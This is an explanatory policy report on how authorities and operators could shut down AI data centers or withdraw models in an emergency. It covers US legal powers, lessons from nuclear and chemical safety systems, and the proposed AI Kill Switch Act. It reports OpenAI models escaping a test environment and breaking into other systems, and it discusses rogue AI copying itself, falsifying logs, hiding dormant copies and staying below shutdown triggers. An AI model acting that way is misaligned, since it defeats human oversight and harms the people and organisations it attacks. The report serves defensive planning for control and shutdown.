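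Lawyers disagree about whether the Gulf strikes were lawful, partly because nobody has published evidence that any military was using those sites. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or planned military use, but that the public facts do not allow a definitive judgement. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) leans further towards calling them unlawful, but also notes how little information is available. Scholars consulted by The Intercept (2026) stressed that military use of a cloud can make it a target. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, holds that data centers should not count as lawful targets and wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming such targets.

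One precaution is to keep military work out of data centers that serve civilians. The law already requires states to take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from attacks. Just Security suggests building dedicated military data centers or, where a state can't separate the two, keeping military work away from health and banking data. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that technology companies in conflict zones face growing legal risks, including becoming targets and being held liable.

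Distance from the fighting gives limited protection. Israel's military intelligence reportedly stored intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. UNIDIR warns that a country at war might feel compelled to strike data centers in neutral states to cut off its enemy's computing, which could spread the conflict. Distance from homes can make an attack easier to justify because, with fewer civilians nearby, there is less expected harm to weigh against the military advantage.

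These rules apply only once an armed conflict exists. If a state bombed a rival's AI campus in peacetime, lawyers would first ask whether the attack had violated the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force. Neither the rules nor the ban is at issue when a government asks a company on its own territory to switch off its servers.

### Which harms distance reduces

Distance mainly protects people from physical dangers at the site. The other harms need different remedies.

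| Harm | Does building far from people reduce it? | What else would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust, smoke or fire near homes | Yes | Switching off the generators together with the chips |
| Deaths in an attack on the site | Yes for neighbours, no for staff | Keeping military work elsewhere |
| Loss of services that run at the site | No | Tested backups in another region |
| Loss of an AI model that people rely on | No | A substitute model, or a way to work without one |
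| Slow arrival of police and engineers | No, it makes this worse | Authorised staff on site at all hours |
| Voltage problems for other grid customers | Only if they do not share the same part of the grid | Stopping in stages |

Shutting down a remote campus that only trains models would harm the public least, mostly because nobody besides its owner depends on it. If the owner later rented half the chips to banks and hospitals, a shutdown would do much more harm, even though the nearest house would be just as far away.

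## Who can lawfully order a site to stop, and how quickly?

A company can switch off its own computers without a court's permission, but an official who wants to force it to do so needs a legal power that covers the emergency. Several US powers can take effect within about a day. Most of them exist to protect the electricity supply, however, and a data center can usually comply by running on its own generators instead of shutting down.

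### OpenAI's 30 minutes

An incident in July 2026 led Congress to ask OpenAI how it would stop one of its own systems, and OpenAI has explained how. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and compromised other organisations' systems, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems, according to a letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office. In August, Casar and Doris Matsui, both Democrats, led 31 members of Congress in sending OpenAI more than 23 questions, the blogger Goryachev reports.

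OpenAI replied about three weeks later that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). For now, people decide whether to pause an activity. The Next Web (2026) reports that an automated alert pages researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and must pause the activity if they can't.

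Under this procedure, staff who are still unsure after half an hour must stop the system. But if a government goes to court, the system keeps running until the government persuades a judge.

Thirty minutes is much faster than any government procedure, but in that time an unrestricted 10-gigabit link could send out two full copies of a trillion-parameter model. The delay would matter much less with a tight cap on outgoing traffic.

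The 30 minutes also start only when an alert goes out. Axios reported that OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's engineers had already studied the incident when the company made that estimate. Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, are less encouraging. Its monitors faced each of 40 simulated attacks ten times. They missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

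In a second letter, published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar called OpenAI's answers "insufficient" and complained that the company had not released its logs. Without the logs, outsiders can't check how quickly OpenAI could have noticed and stopped the models.

Pausing an agent is also different from shutting down a site. At Abilene, OpenAI can stop its own software, but Oracle or Crusoe would have to switch off the chips. American law does not require AI companies to keep any means of shutting their models off, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who is sponsoring a bill to require this.

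### What the authorities can use

The table compares the main American legal powers to stop a site. The times for section 202(c) come from orders issued in 2026. The other times are rough estimates that assume officials already know which site they want to stop.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Time to an order | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | A shortage of electricity or a sudden rise in demand | Energy secretary | Same day or next day after a request | Grid supply |
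| Grid security emergency, section 215A of the same act | An attack or solar storm that endangers the grid | President, then energy secretary | Possibly hours | Grid supply, and arguably computing |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | A shortage on the Texas grid | ERCOT, the grid operator | Minutes to hours | Grid supply |
| Utility tariffs and curtailment terms | Unpaid bills, unsafe equipment or a strained grid | Utility or grid operator | Minutes to weeks | Grid supply |
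| Fire codes | An immediate hazard at the building | Fire official | Minutes after arrival | All power to the building |
| Court order | A legal claim and evidence of imminent harm | Judge | Hours to days, plus time to prepare the case | Anything the order covers, including chips and generators |

### Orders to run on diesel

Section 202(c) is the federal government's usual tool for an electricity emergency. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) explains that Congress designed it for wartime and sudden emergencies. The energy secretary can act quickly under it and uses it often. POWER Magazine counted 40 orders and extensions between May 2025 and mid-March 2026.

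Several of the 2026 orders concerned data centers. ERCOT applied for one during a winter storm on 24 January, PJM applied for another two days later, and each received its order the day it applied, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Another PJM order covered a heatwave from 30 June to 3 July, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026).

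On 18 May, for example, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) let PJM direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators. PJM had asked for help the day before because it expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves at the 18 May peak. It could give this instruction only as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of grid alert, when operators start cutting off ordinary customers. It could send the instruction through transmission owners and local distribution companies. Generators that served a critical need, such as those at hospitals, emergency call centers and defence sites, were exempt. PJM also had to give the department, within a day, a list of the generators it had used.

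A data center would have obeyed this order by switching to diesel, and its chips would have kept running. The July order was meant to leave more grid power for homes and their air conditioning, Hale (2026) wrote in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. The Energy Department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston (2026). It treats those generators as a resource, but in an AI emergency officials would want them off.

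Still, these orders show that the federal government can give data centers in 13 states a binding instruction within about a day. But Section 202(c) lets the secretary require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity, which are all ways of supplying it. It does not mention cutting off a customer because of what its computers are doing.

An inventive lawyer might argue that a dangerous AI system is one of the "other causes" of the emergency cited in the May order. That argument became harder to make in September 2026, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the department's order keeping the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its planned retirement in May 2025. The judges warned that such a broad definition of an emergency would lead to repeated federal intervention without a legal basis (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE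 ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). They called the emergency power "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" (Owen Frazier, 2026, *Court kills Trump's emergency coal order*). The ruling could affect other orders too (Proctor, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Michigan Coal-Fired Plant Operating*).

An AI agent breaking into hospital computer systems would be a far more sudden emergency than the retirement of an old coal plant. But a judge would still have to accept that it was an electricity emergency and that delivering less electricity was the right response.

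### An attack on the grid itself

Congress added a stronger power, section 215A, in 2015. It covers cyberattacks, physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms that endanger the grid. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can issue orders without notice or a hearing. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it.

These orders can bind the owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment. A campus that draws power from high-voltage lines might count as a user, so the secretary could arguably order the campus to shut down its computers, as well as order the utility to disconnect it.

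In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, the hacking agent breaks into utilities as well as hospitals. If it threatened the systems that control the grid, the president might be able to invoke section 215A. But the law requires a cyberattack to be a "malicious act", and lawyers could dispute whether software that no human directed can act maliciously. Any order under the section must also protect or restore the grid, so the law would not cover an agent that attacked only hospitals and banks.

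### Curtailment in Texas and PJM

Texas Senate Bill 6 became law in June 2025 and applies to customers that need at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when ERCOT has to shed load. In a shortage, ERCOT can also tell large customers with backup generators to run them or draw less from the grid.

In an AI emergency, a utility could use the equipment to disconnect a campus within minutes. But the law lets ERCOT act only during a power shortage. If a dangerous AI system were running at a Texas campus when power was plentiful, this law would give ERCOT no grounds to disconnect the campus. Fully off-grid campuses would not be affected even during a shortage.

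PJM's rules are less settled. The trade publication RTO Insider reported that federal regulators expected PJM to propose a "connect-and-manage" framework that would require large loads to cut their grid use when the system was strained. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that in October 2026 regulators rejected a plan to make data centers bear more responsibility during shortages. Even if approved, the plan would have done little for emergency planners, because a data center can cut its grid use and keep computing on its own power.

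Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a data center with its own power plant could choose to buy "non-firm" transmission service, which the grid operator can interrupt more easily. In return, the developer may avoid expensive grid upgrades and long delays. But the sites most likely to choose this option already make most of their own power, so interrupting their grid service would have the least effect on their chips.

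Other disconnections depend on the utility's tariff, a public document, approved by its regulator, that sets prices and conditions of service. Tariffs commonly let a utility disconnect a customer after several warnings about unpaid bills, or immediately if faulty equipment endangers people or the grid. They don't usually list dangerous software as a reason, so a utility that disconnected a paying customer over it might be violating its tariff.

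### Fire officers, judges and the network

Fire officials have one of the few powers that can stop a whole building within minutes. The International Fire Code, which many American states and cities have adopted, lets them have utilities disconnected to remove an immediate hazard. The fire department that switched off both the grid supply and the generators at an Amazon site in the Emirates faced an obvious hazard, but during a loss of control, the building might look normal while the victims were in other states. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that grid rules were not designed for a computing facility that could suddenly harm people thousands of miles away.

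A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing from the other side if sworn evidence shows immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days and can be extended. It could tell a data center's operator to stop particular racks, or to shut down every chip and generator on the campus.

In 2011, the US Justice Department set a useful precedent when it got a restraining order against the people behind Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords from infected computers. The court let it take over the servers that controlled the program and send infected machines a command to stop running it. This was close to a system shutdown, since nobody had to visit the machines. But investigators had been able to prepare their case, and Coreflood could not argue with its owners or invent a new way to communicate.

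To get a court order stopping a site in an AI emergency, government lawyers would need a legal claim, such as a violation of hacking or fraud law, and evidence linking the harm to that site. If the AI system had falsified its operator's logs, the evidence would have to come from the victims or the network companies. Assembling the case could take days, though a judge might then sign the order within hours.

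Different parts of the government might also disagree about whether to stop a site. In the lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Southaven, the Justice Department intervened on the company's side. The Defense Department said the data center they power was critical to national security, and disclosed that the military had used xAI's model Grok in the war with Iran (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). If Mississippi or Tennessee asked a judge to stop that site in an emergency, federal lawyers might argue for keeping it on.

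Disconnecting a site from the internet raises similar problems. Under the Communications Act, the president can close communications facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. It is doubtful whether an AI system with no country behind it could count as a threat of war.

### The Brown University finding

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow and had to be stopped by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". They consider a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and that its developer can no longer shut down. They exclude threats to civilisation because officials might quickly disregard the law in such a case.

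The paper identifies five failure modes, including the difficulty of finding where the agent is running, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. It considers the courts the realistic route if a company won't act voluntarily. It also criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

In their invented case, the hacking agent runs on rented machines in a colocation building. There is no electricity shortage, so section 202(c) and curtailment rules don't apply, and there is no fire, so fire-safety powers don't either. Section 215A might apply because the agent has broken into utilities, but only if the intrusions endanger the grid. The remaining power in the table is a court order, which would be best directed at the colocation operator because it can switch off just the rented racks.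 The utility could only cut power to the whole building, and the building's generators would then start.

Colgan and colleagues therefore seem to be right about the law, but their conclusion about speed is less certain. They exclude agents that can quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. An agent that can't move will still be in the same building when a court order arrives two days later. The delay would let it attack more organisations, which could be very serious if they were hospitals, but the shutdown would still work. Speed matters most for an agent that could move if it had a few hours or days to find new hardware. Heatmap News notes that a rogue agent might copy itself while the authorities were still going through the courts.

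### Acting first and litigating later

One reply to Colgan and colleagues is that officials often act first and defend themselves in court later. The Campbell coal plant, for example, had stayed open 468 days past its planned retirement by the time the court ruled. Two months later, the Department of Energy issued its seventh order for the plant, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) notes that the Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic before a court struck the decision down. An emergency shutdown might last only a week, so it could be over long before judges decided whether it was legal.

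However, officials can act before going to a judge only if someone carries out their order. The coal plant's owner had to keep running a plant it already knew how to run. This has cost more than $300 million so far, Walton reports, but the costs fell largely on customers. A utility asked to disconnect a 1,000-megawatt AI campus would be cutting off a customer that may earn around $30 million a day. The utility's lawyers would want to know who would pay if the order turned out to be illegal. If they advised the utility to refuse, the officials would have to go to a judge first.

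The AI company could ask a court for its own restraining order within hours, although a judge would probably hesitate to restart a system that the government said was attacking hospitals. The September ruling may make utilities more cautious, since they can now cite a court's finding that the energy secretary exceeded his authority.

So a determined president and a cooperative utility could probably disconnect a site within hours, whatever the courts later decided. That is a good answer to the legal half of the Brown argument but not the physical half, because an ordinary data center would still have its batteries and diesel, which the utility doesn't control. Officials willing to take a legal risk would do better to send the order to the operator, who can stop the chips.

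### Withdrawing a model without cutting power

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models, without involving a utility. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's actions that summer amounted to a licensing system in practice.

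Export controls govern the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. The department can impose them without going to court first, and a company that ignores them risks heavy penalties. Anthropic could withdraw the models wherever they ran, so officials did not have to find the data centers or worry about backup power and the stability of the grid. Withdrawing the models left the chips available for other work.

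For a commercial model whose developer cooperates, ordering the developer to withdraw the model is much better than disconnecting sites. It is also easy to reverse, as the models' return after 19 days shows. But it relied on Anthropic still controlling the models and obeying the order. In the Brown case, the developer has no operational control over the adapted agent, so an order to the developer would achieve nothing. Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't prove that the developer has stopped running it internally.

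The European Commission has a similar power under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to require a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model from the EU market, The Next Web reported. The Commission can first evaluate the model and discuss the problem with the provider. A provider that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

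This gives the Commission a clearer legal basis than American officials have under electricity law, because it can act on the risk from the model itself. But the authority applies to a product on the European market, and the procedure suits a risk that develops over weeks. The authority doesn't let the Commission cut power to a data center, and copies of the model that serve American users from Texas or Indiana would keep running.

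## What do other industries do to make sure a shutdown works?

An official who wants to shut down a data center may have to find a legal power, a willing company and the right breaker during the emergency. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and stock exchanges work this out in advance. They choose a trigger, install equipment that responds to it, and usually let the equipment act before anyone calls a manager. Feldgoise and colleagues cite industrial shutdown systems as an established example of the kill switches that policymakers now want for AI.

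### Reactor trips

A reactor trip, or scram, is the sudden shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Control rods drop into the core and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Instruments constantly monitor the coolant temperature, pressure and reactor power, according to *What is a Reactor Trip and How Does it Protect the Plant?* (Miranda, 2012), a blog post from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. If a reading passes its limit, the rods go in automatically and shut the reactor down in about three seconds. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand.

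US federal regulations require a nuclear reactor's protection system to act automatically, and no single failure may disable it (eCFR). The system must be separate enough from the ordinary controls that the reactor can still be stopped if they fail. Staff must be able to test it while the reactor is running. If it loses power, it must fail into a safe state or one that the designers have shown to be acceptable. Some of these details may change, because the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules in September 2026, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

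One American reactor design is fail-safe because electric power holds the control rods out of the core and cutting that power releases them, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*. The rods have a main and a secondary power supply, and a rapid shutdown has to interrupt both. A data center with a grid connection and its own generators has the same problem on a larger scale, because both sources have to be cut.

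A system that stops whenever something breaks could stop too often. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a common solution, which divides a reactor's sensors between two channels. A broken sensor counts as a danger signal, but the reactor shuts down only when at least one sensor in each channel has detected a problem or failed. One faulty sensor therefore can't shut down the reactor.

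Nuclear plants also decide in advance who may act. In an emergency, a plant can depart from the conditions of its licence if a licensed senior operator approves, according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. The plant then has an hour to report the departure to the NRC. It has four hours to report an unplanned trip of a running reactor.

### What went wrong at Salem

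These arrangements failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983. Twice in four days, both of the breakers that should have automatically shut down one of its reactors failed to open. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to worn relays that the plant had not maintained properly. The spare breaker did not help because poor maintenance had affected both. Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time. According to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, they did so about 30 seconds after the second failure, and the manual control worked because it used different relays in the same breakers.

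Data in the control room had shown the first failure, but staff didn't notice it and restarted the reactor with the faulty breakers. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The agency then told all plants, in *Generic Letter 83-28*, to make sure they fully understood the cause of any unplanned shutdown, and how the safety equipment had responded, before restarting. After an emergency stop at a data center, staff would likewise need to check that each breaker had opened and that the AI system was under control.

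### Safety instrumented systems

Chemical plants and refineries use safety instrumented systems. Each has sensors, a logic solver (a small dedicated computer) and final elements, usually valves, that bring the process to a safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD* describes one for a storage tank. An ordinary control system regulates how fast the tank fills. If that system's valve sticks open, the tank could overflow, so the tank also has a separate level sensor, logic solver and shutdown valve that can stop the flow.

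A fuel depot at Buncefield in England had a separate high-level switch like this. In December 2005, the ordinary gauge on a petrol tank stuck, and the switch should have stopped the filling. But a lever on the switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, and nobody had fitted one. The depot's staff had not understood what the padlock was for. Petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. An emergency breaker at a data center could fail similarly, for example if an electrician bypassed it during maintenance and forgot to restore it.

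### Trading halts

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply late in the afternoon. The halts are automatic, so nobody has to judge whether the panic is justified. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, and each time the exchanges reopened with an auction that gathered orders before setting prices.

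A published trigger can also change people's behaviour. China introduced a similar system in January 2016, which paused trading when the market moved 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt. Regulators suspended the system within a week. An AI system that knew the exact trigger for a shutdown might stay just below it.

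Market-wide halts also fail to stop a problem confined to one company. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The market as a whole had not fallen nearly enough to trigger a halt. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's engineers made it worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly. They would have done better to disconnect the whole trading system before looking for the fault.

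### Applying the principles to a data center

Five principles recur in these industries, though stock exchanges follow the first one less closely, since their own trading systems carry out the halts.

| Principle | What it could mean at an AI data center |
|---|---|
| A stop channel separate from the normal controls | Breakers that staff can open by hand even if an AI system has compromised the management software |
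| Failure to a safe state | Chips that stop when they no longer receive a regular signal, as with an expiring licence |
| Authority delegated in advance | A shift supervisor who may stop the site without calling head office |
| Regular tests | Scheduled stops of one section at a time, with the batteries and generators ready to start |
| A controlled restart | Staff find the cause, secure the model weights and inspect the breakers before restoring power |

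OpenAI's 30-minute rule already gives authority to the staff who answer an alert. Making data centers fail to a safe state is harder, because they switch to batteries and keep running when they lose power. Designers could keep the batteries for ordinary power cuts and add a separate stop circuit that opens the breakers if its own signal disappears. But one broken wire could then cost a large campus over $1 million an hour in revenue, so the designers would probably require two circuits to trip before the breakers open, as in a reactor.

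Tests need to cover the whole emergency sequence. The NRC expects this for emergency cooling systems, according to its *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996). If a data center tested its grid breaker but not the controls that keep the generators off, it could pass the test and still keep computing in an emergency.

### The chance that a stop fails

Engineers have a simple formula for how often a single shutdown channel will fail when someone needs it:

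average probability of failure on demand ≈ undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The failure rate counts only faults that would prevent a shutdown and that nobody notices until the next test or emergency. The formula divides by two because such a fault can occur at any time between tests, so on average it is present for half the interval.

Lundteigen and Rausand use the example of a component with two such failures per million hours and a test once a year, which is every 8,760 hours:

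0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00876, or about 0.9%

The chemical industry grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, and this result would fall within level 2, which covers 0.1% to 1%. It sounds reliable enough. But suppose that a campus has 100 separate breakers, each equally reliable, and every one has to open. If their faults are independent, the chance that they all do is:

(1 − 0.00876)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.41, or 41%

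If each breaker fed an equal share of the 400,000 chips, one stuck breaker would leave 4,000 chips running. That is about 55 standard racks, enough to run 55 copies of a model that fits in one rack.

These numbers are illustrative, because the failure rate comes from a textbook example rather than measurements of data center breakers, and staff might be able to free a stuck breaker or switch off its racks another way. Still, the calculation shows why testing matters at a large site. With monthly tests, each breaker's failure probability would fall to about 0.07%, and the chance that all 100 work would rise to 93%. If each test stopped a breaker's chips for one hour, the campus would lose 12 hours of computing a year, or about 0.14% of its revenue. That loss seems small, although restarting large training jobs would add to it.

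If one main breaker carries all the power to the chips, only that breaker has to open, so with yearly tests the chance of a successful shutdown is 99.1%. With two main breakers in a row, either of which can cut the power, the formula for independent faults gives a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. However, if a tenth of the faults affect both breakers at once, as the poor maintenance at Salem did, the probability rises to about 1 in 1,000. Adding more identical breakers helps much less than finding out what could disable them all.

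The main breaker has to sit between the chips and every source of power, including the generators and batteries. Opening it at full load would remove the whole campus's demand from the grid at once. Operators could avoid this by opening the 100 smaller breakers in stages, then opening the main one to cut power to any chips whose breakers had stuck. If all the faults were independent, the chance that any chips kept running would be about 0.5%, and the grid would lose very little load in the last step.

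An AI system that runs at many sites has no single breaker that cuts power to all of them. The nearest equivalent is the developer's ability to withdraw the copies it controls.

### Keeping critical infrastructure running

Power stations, hospitals and waterworks are critical infrastructure, meaning their failure would seriously harm a country, so governments want them to keep running. The owners of these facilities duplicate important equipment and protect it against attacks and accidents. After a blackout, utilities try to reconnect the most important customers first.

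NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards are mandatory for the companies that own and operate the North American high-voltage grid. Companies must identify the computer systems the grid depends on, control access to them, check the backgrounds of people who use the important ones, report cyberattacks and keep recovery plans. They must test the recovery plans for the more important systems at least every 15 months. Every two years, NERC also runs GridEx, an exercise in which utilities and government agencies respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks.

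Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, a category that also includes energy and water. The government promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies and help coordinating the emergency services. The designation did not itself give ministers the power to order a data center to shut down.

The United States designates 16 sectors as critical, and data centers are not among them. *Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, proposes making AI data centers the seventeenth. It argues that government agencies and infrastructure operators increasingly rely on AI, so an interruption could spread to other essential services, and that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response. Its stated aim is "continuity of compute". Almost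 all the extra investment it calls for by 2030, at least $500 billion, would go towards more AI computing, with $2 billion for cyber and physical defences.

### How designation would affect a shutdown

Designation could give emergency planners much of the information they now lack. A lead agency could keep a register of large sites with the names and phone numbers of people who can act at any hour. The American Security Project also wants officials to map each site's dependence on power, water and communications, and to hold joint exercises. The maps would also show where an authorised person could stop a site, and the exercises could include a shutdown order as well as an attack.

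Better security could also help, because an insider could sabotage a data center or help an AI system by ignoring a shutdown order or restarting the machines. In its January 2026 plan for its standards, NERC gave insiders the highest threat rating for the grid. The American Security Project points out that no general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers.

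Designation might also lead customers to arrange better backups, so officials would hesitate less to shut down a site. But backups could defeat the shutdown if they also covered the AI system. The American Security Project says fully fault-tolerant data centers have duplicates of everything, including power, cooling and AI hardware, with standby sites sometimes hundreds of miles away. If a site were shut down, software designed to keep a service running might start the dangerous model somewhere else. New security standards might also push a site such as Fairwater Atlanta to add backup power for its GPUs, and a utility could not switch that power off.

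Giving an AI campus priority for power restoration also conflicts with being able to shut it down. A utility that treated the campus like a hospital would be reluctant to disconnect it and would try to restore its power quickly. A company resisting a shutdown could argue in court that the government had called its computing essential. Any designation as essential should therefore state that a shutdown order overrides the duty to keep running, and that nobody may restore power until the person in charge of the emergency agrees.

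The proposal would also miss many sites large enough to run a finished model. It recommends using the threshold in a 2025 executive order, which covers data center projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI.

Nuclear plants belong to one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, yet every reactor must be able to trip, or shut down quickly. Backup power keeps the cooling and instruments working after the chain reaction stops. A rule for AI data centers could similarly require backup power for cooling, security and other customers' essential services, while letting authorised staff cut every power supply to the AI chips.

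### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a reactor that has been shut down, an AI system might start a copy of itself in another state. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies that restart after the emergency.

Reactor instruments can also break, but their errors aren't deliberate attempts to prevent a shutdown. The formula for failure on demand assumes that faults occur at random, but an adversary would look for a breaker that nobody had tested, or persuade a technician to bypass it. The chance of failure could then be much higher than 0.9%. Watching the breaker open and measuring the power beyond it provides better evidence of a shutdown than a message on a screen.

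Industrial shutdown systems are usually triggered by a clear measurement, such as temperature or pressure. No comparable measurement shows that people have lost control of an AI system, and Anthropic's monitors missed many simulated attacks. Some warning signs can be measured, however. For example, a device on the network line could disconnect the machines that store a model's weights if they sent out more data than planned. It might miss a slow leak, but it would work without any judgment about what the AI system intended.

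Most industrial shutdowns also lead to a known safe state. A reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down, but engineers know how much and for how long. Switching off the chips at an AI campus is safe for the equipment if the operator does it in the right order. Whether it also makes people safe depends on where else the AI system is running and who relied on it.

Finally, reactors and chemical plants have decades of experience with real shutdowns. Salem's operators had to trip their reactor twice in ordinary operation, which exposed the worn relays before a serious accident did. At a data center campus that almost never stops, a failed breaker could go unnoticed for years.

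## What would proposed laws and siting conditions change?

The main American proposal would require AI companies to be able to switch off their models, while a British one would let a government minister shut down a whole data center. Neither has become law. Utilities, states and cities already attach conditions to the permits and grid connections that data centers need, and they could use such conditions to prepare sites for an emergency shutdown.

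### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, gives two reasons for the bill. One is the break-in, and the other is that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

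Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have duties only if all of these were true:

- Developing the AI system took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- The company runs the system, or a product built on it, and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

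The computing threshold is low by today's standards. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, and the Abilene campus could do that much work in about two days. The revenue threshold excludes far more companies. A start-up with a powerful new model would be exempt until the year after its sales reached $500 million, and a group that gave away a model's weights might never be covered. The Act also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, however capable they are.

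The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could close some of these gaps, because the Act would require it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that. DHS would have to consider what the systems can do and how developers release their weights, but also the burden on small businesses.

### What would trigger an order

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. DHS would write the detailed requirements and would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, giving it fewer chips, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. A hospital, for example, could then keep a less capable assistant instead of losing the service.

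DHS could issue an order after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

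Only the second of these requires any harm, so DHS could act early. The last is broad enough that it might cover an agent that merely misunderstood its instructions. But the secretary can give an order only after deciding that an incident has occurred. Companies would have 15 days to report one, while a model's weights could leave a site within minutes.

The Act excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the Act might not have applied to the incident its sponsors cite. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended once the models escaped, since the Act's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. Even then, the Act might not apply, because nobody outside OpenAI was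 using the model.

### Who decides, and what happens if the company refuses

The homeland security secretary would decide whether to issue the order, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would not need a judge's approval. The company would have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then have to verify that the company had obeyed, for example by inspecting the site.

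A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

The Act would set penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. Even the higher penalty is less than the $27 to 33 million a day that a 1,000-megawatt campus may earn. DHS could impose a penalty only after notice and the chance of a hearing, so penalties would not stop a violation quickly. If a company refused to comply, the attorney general could take it to court. The government would again have to wait for a judge, although it would have a much clearer legal claim than it has today.

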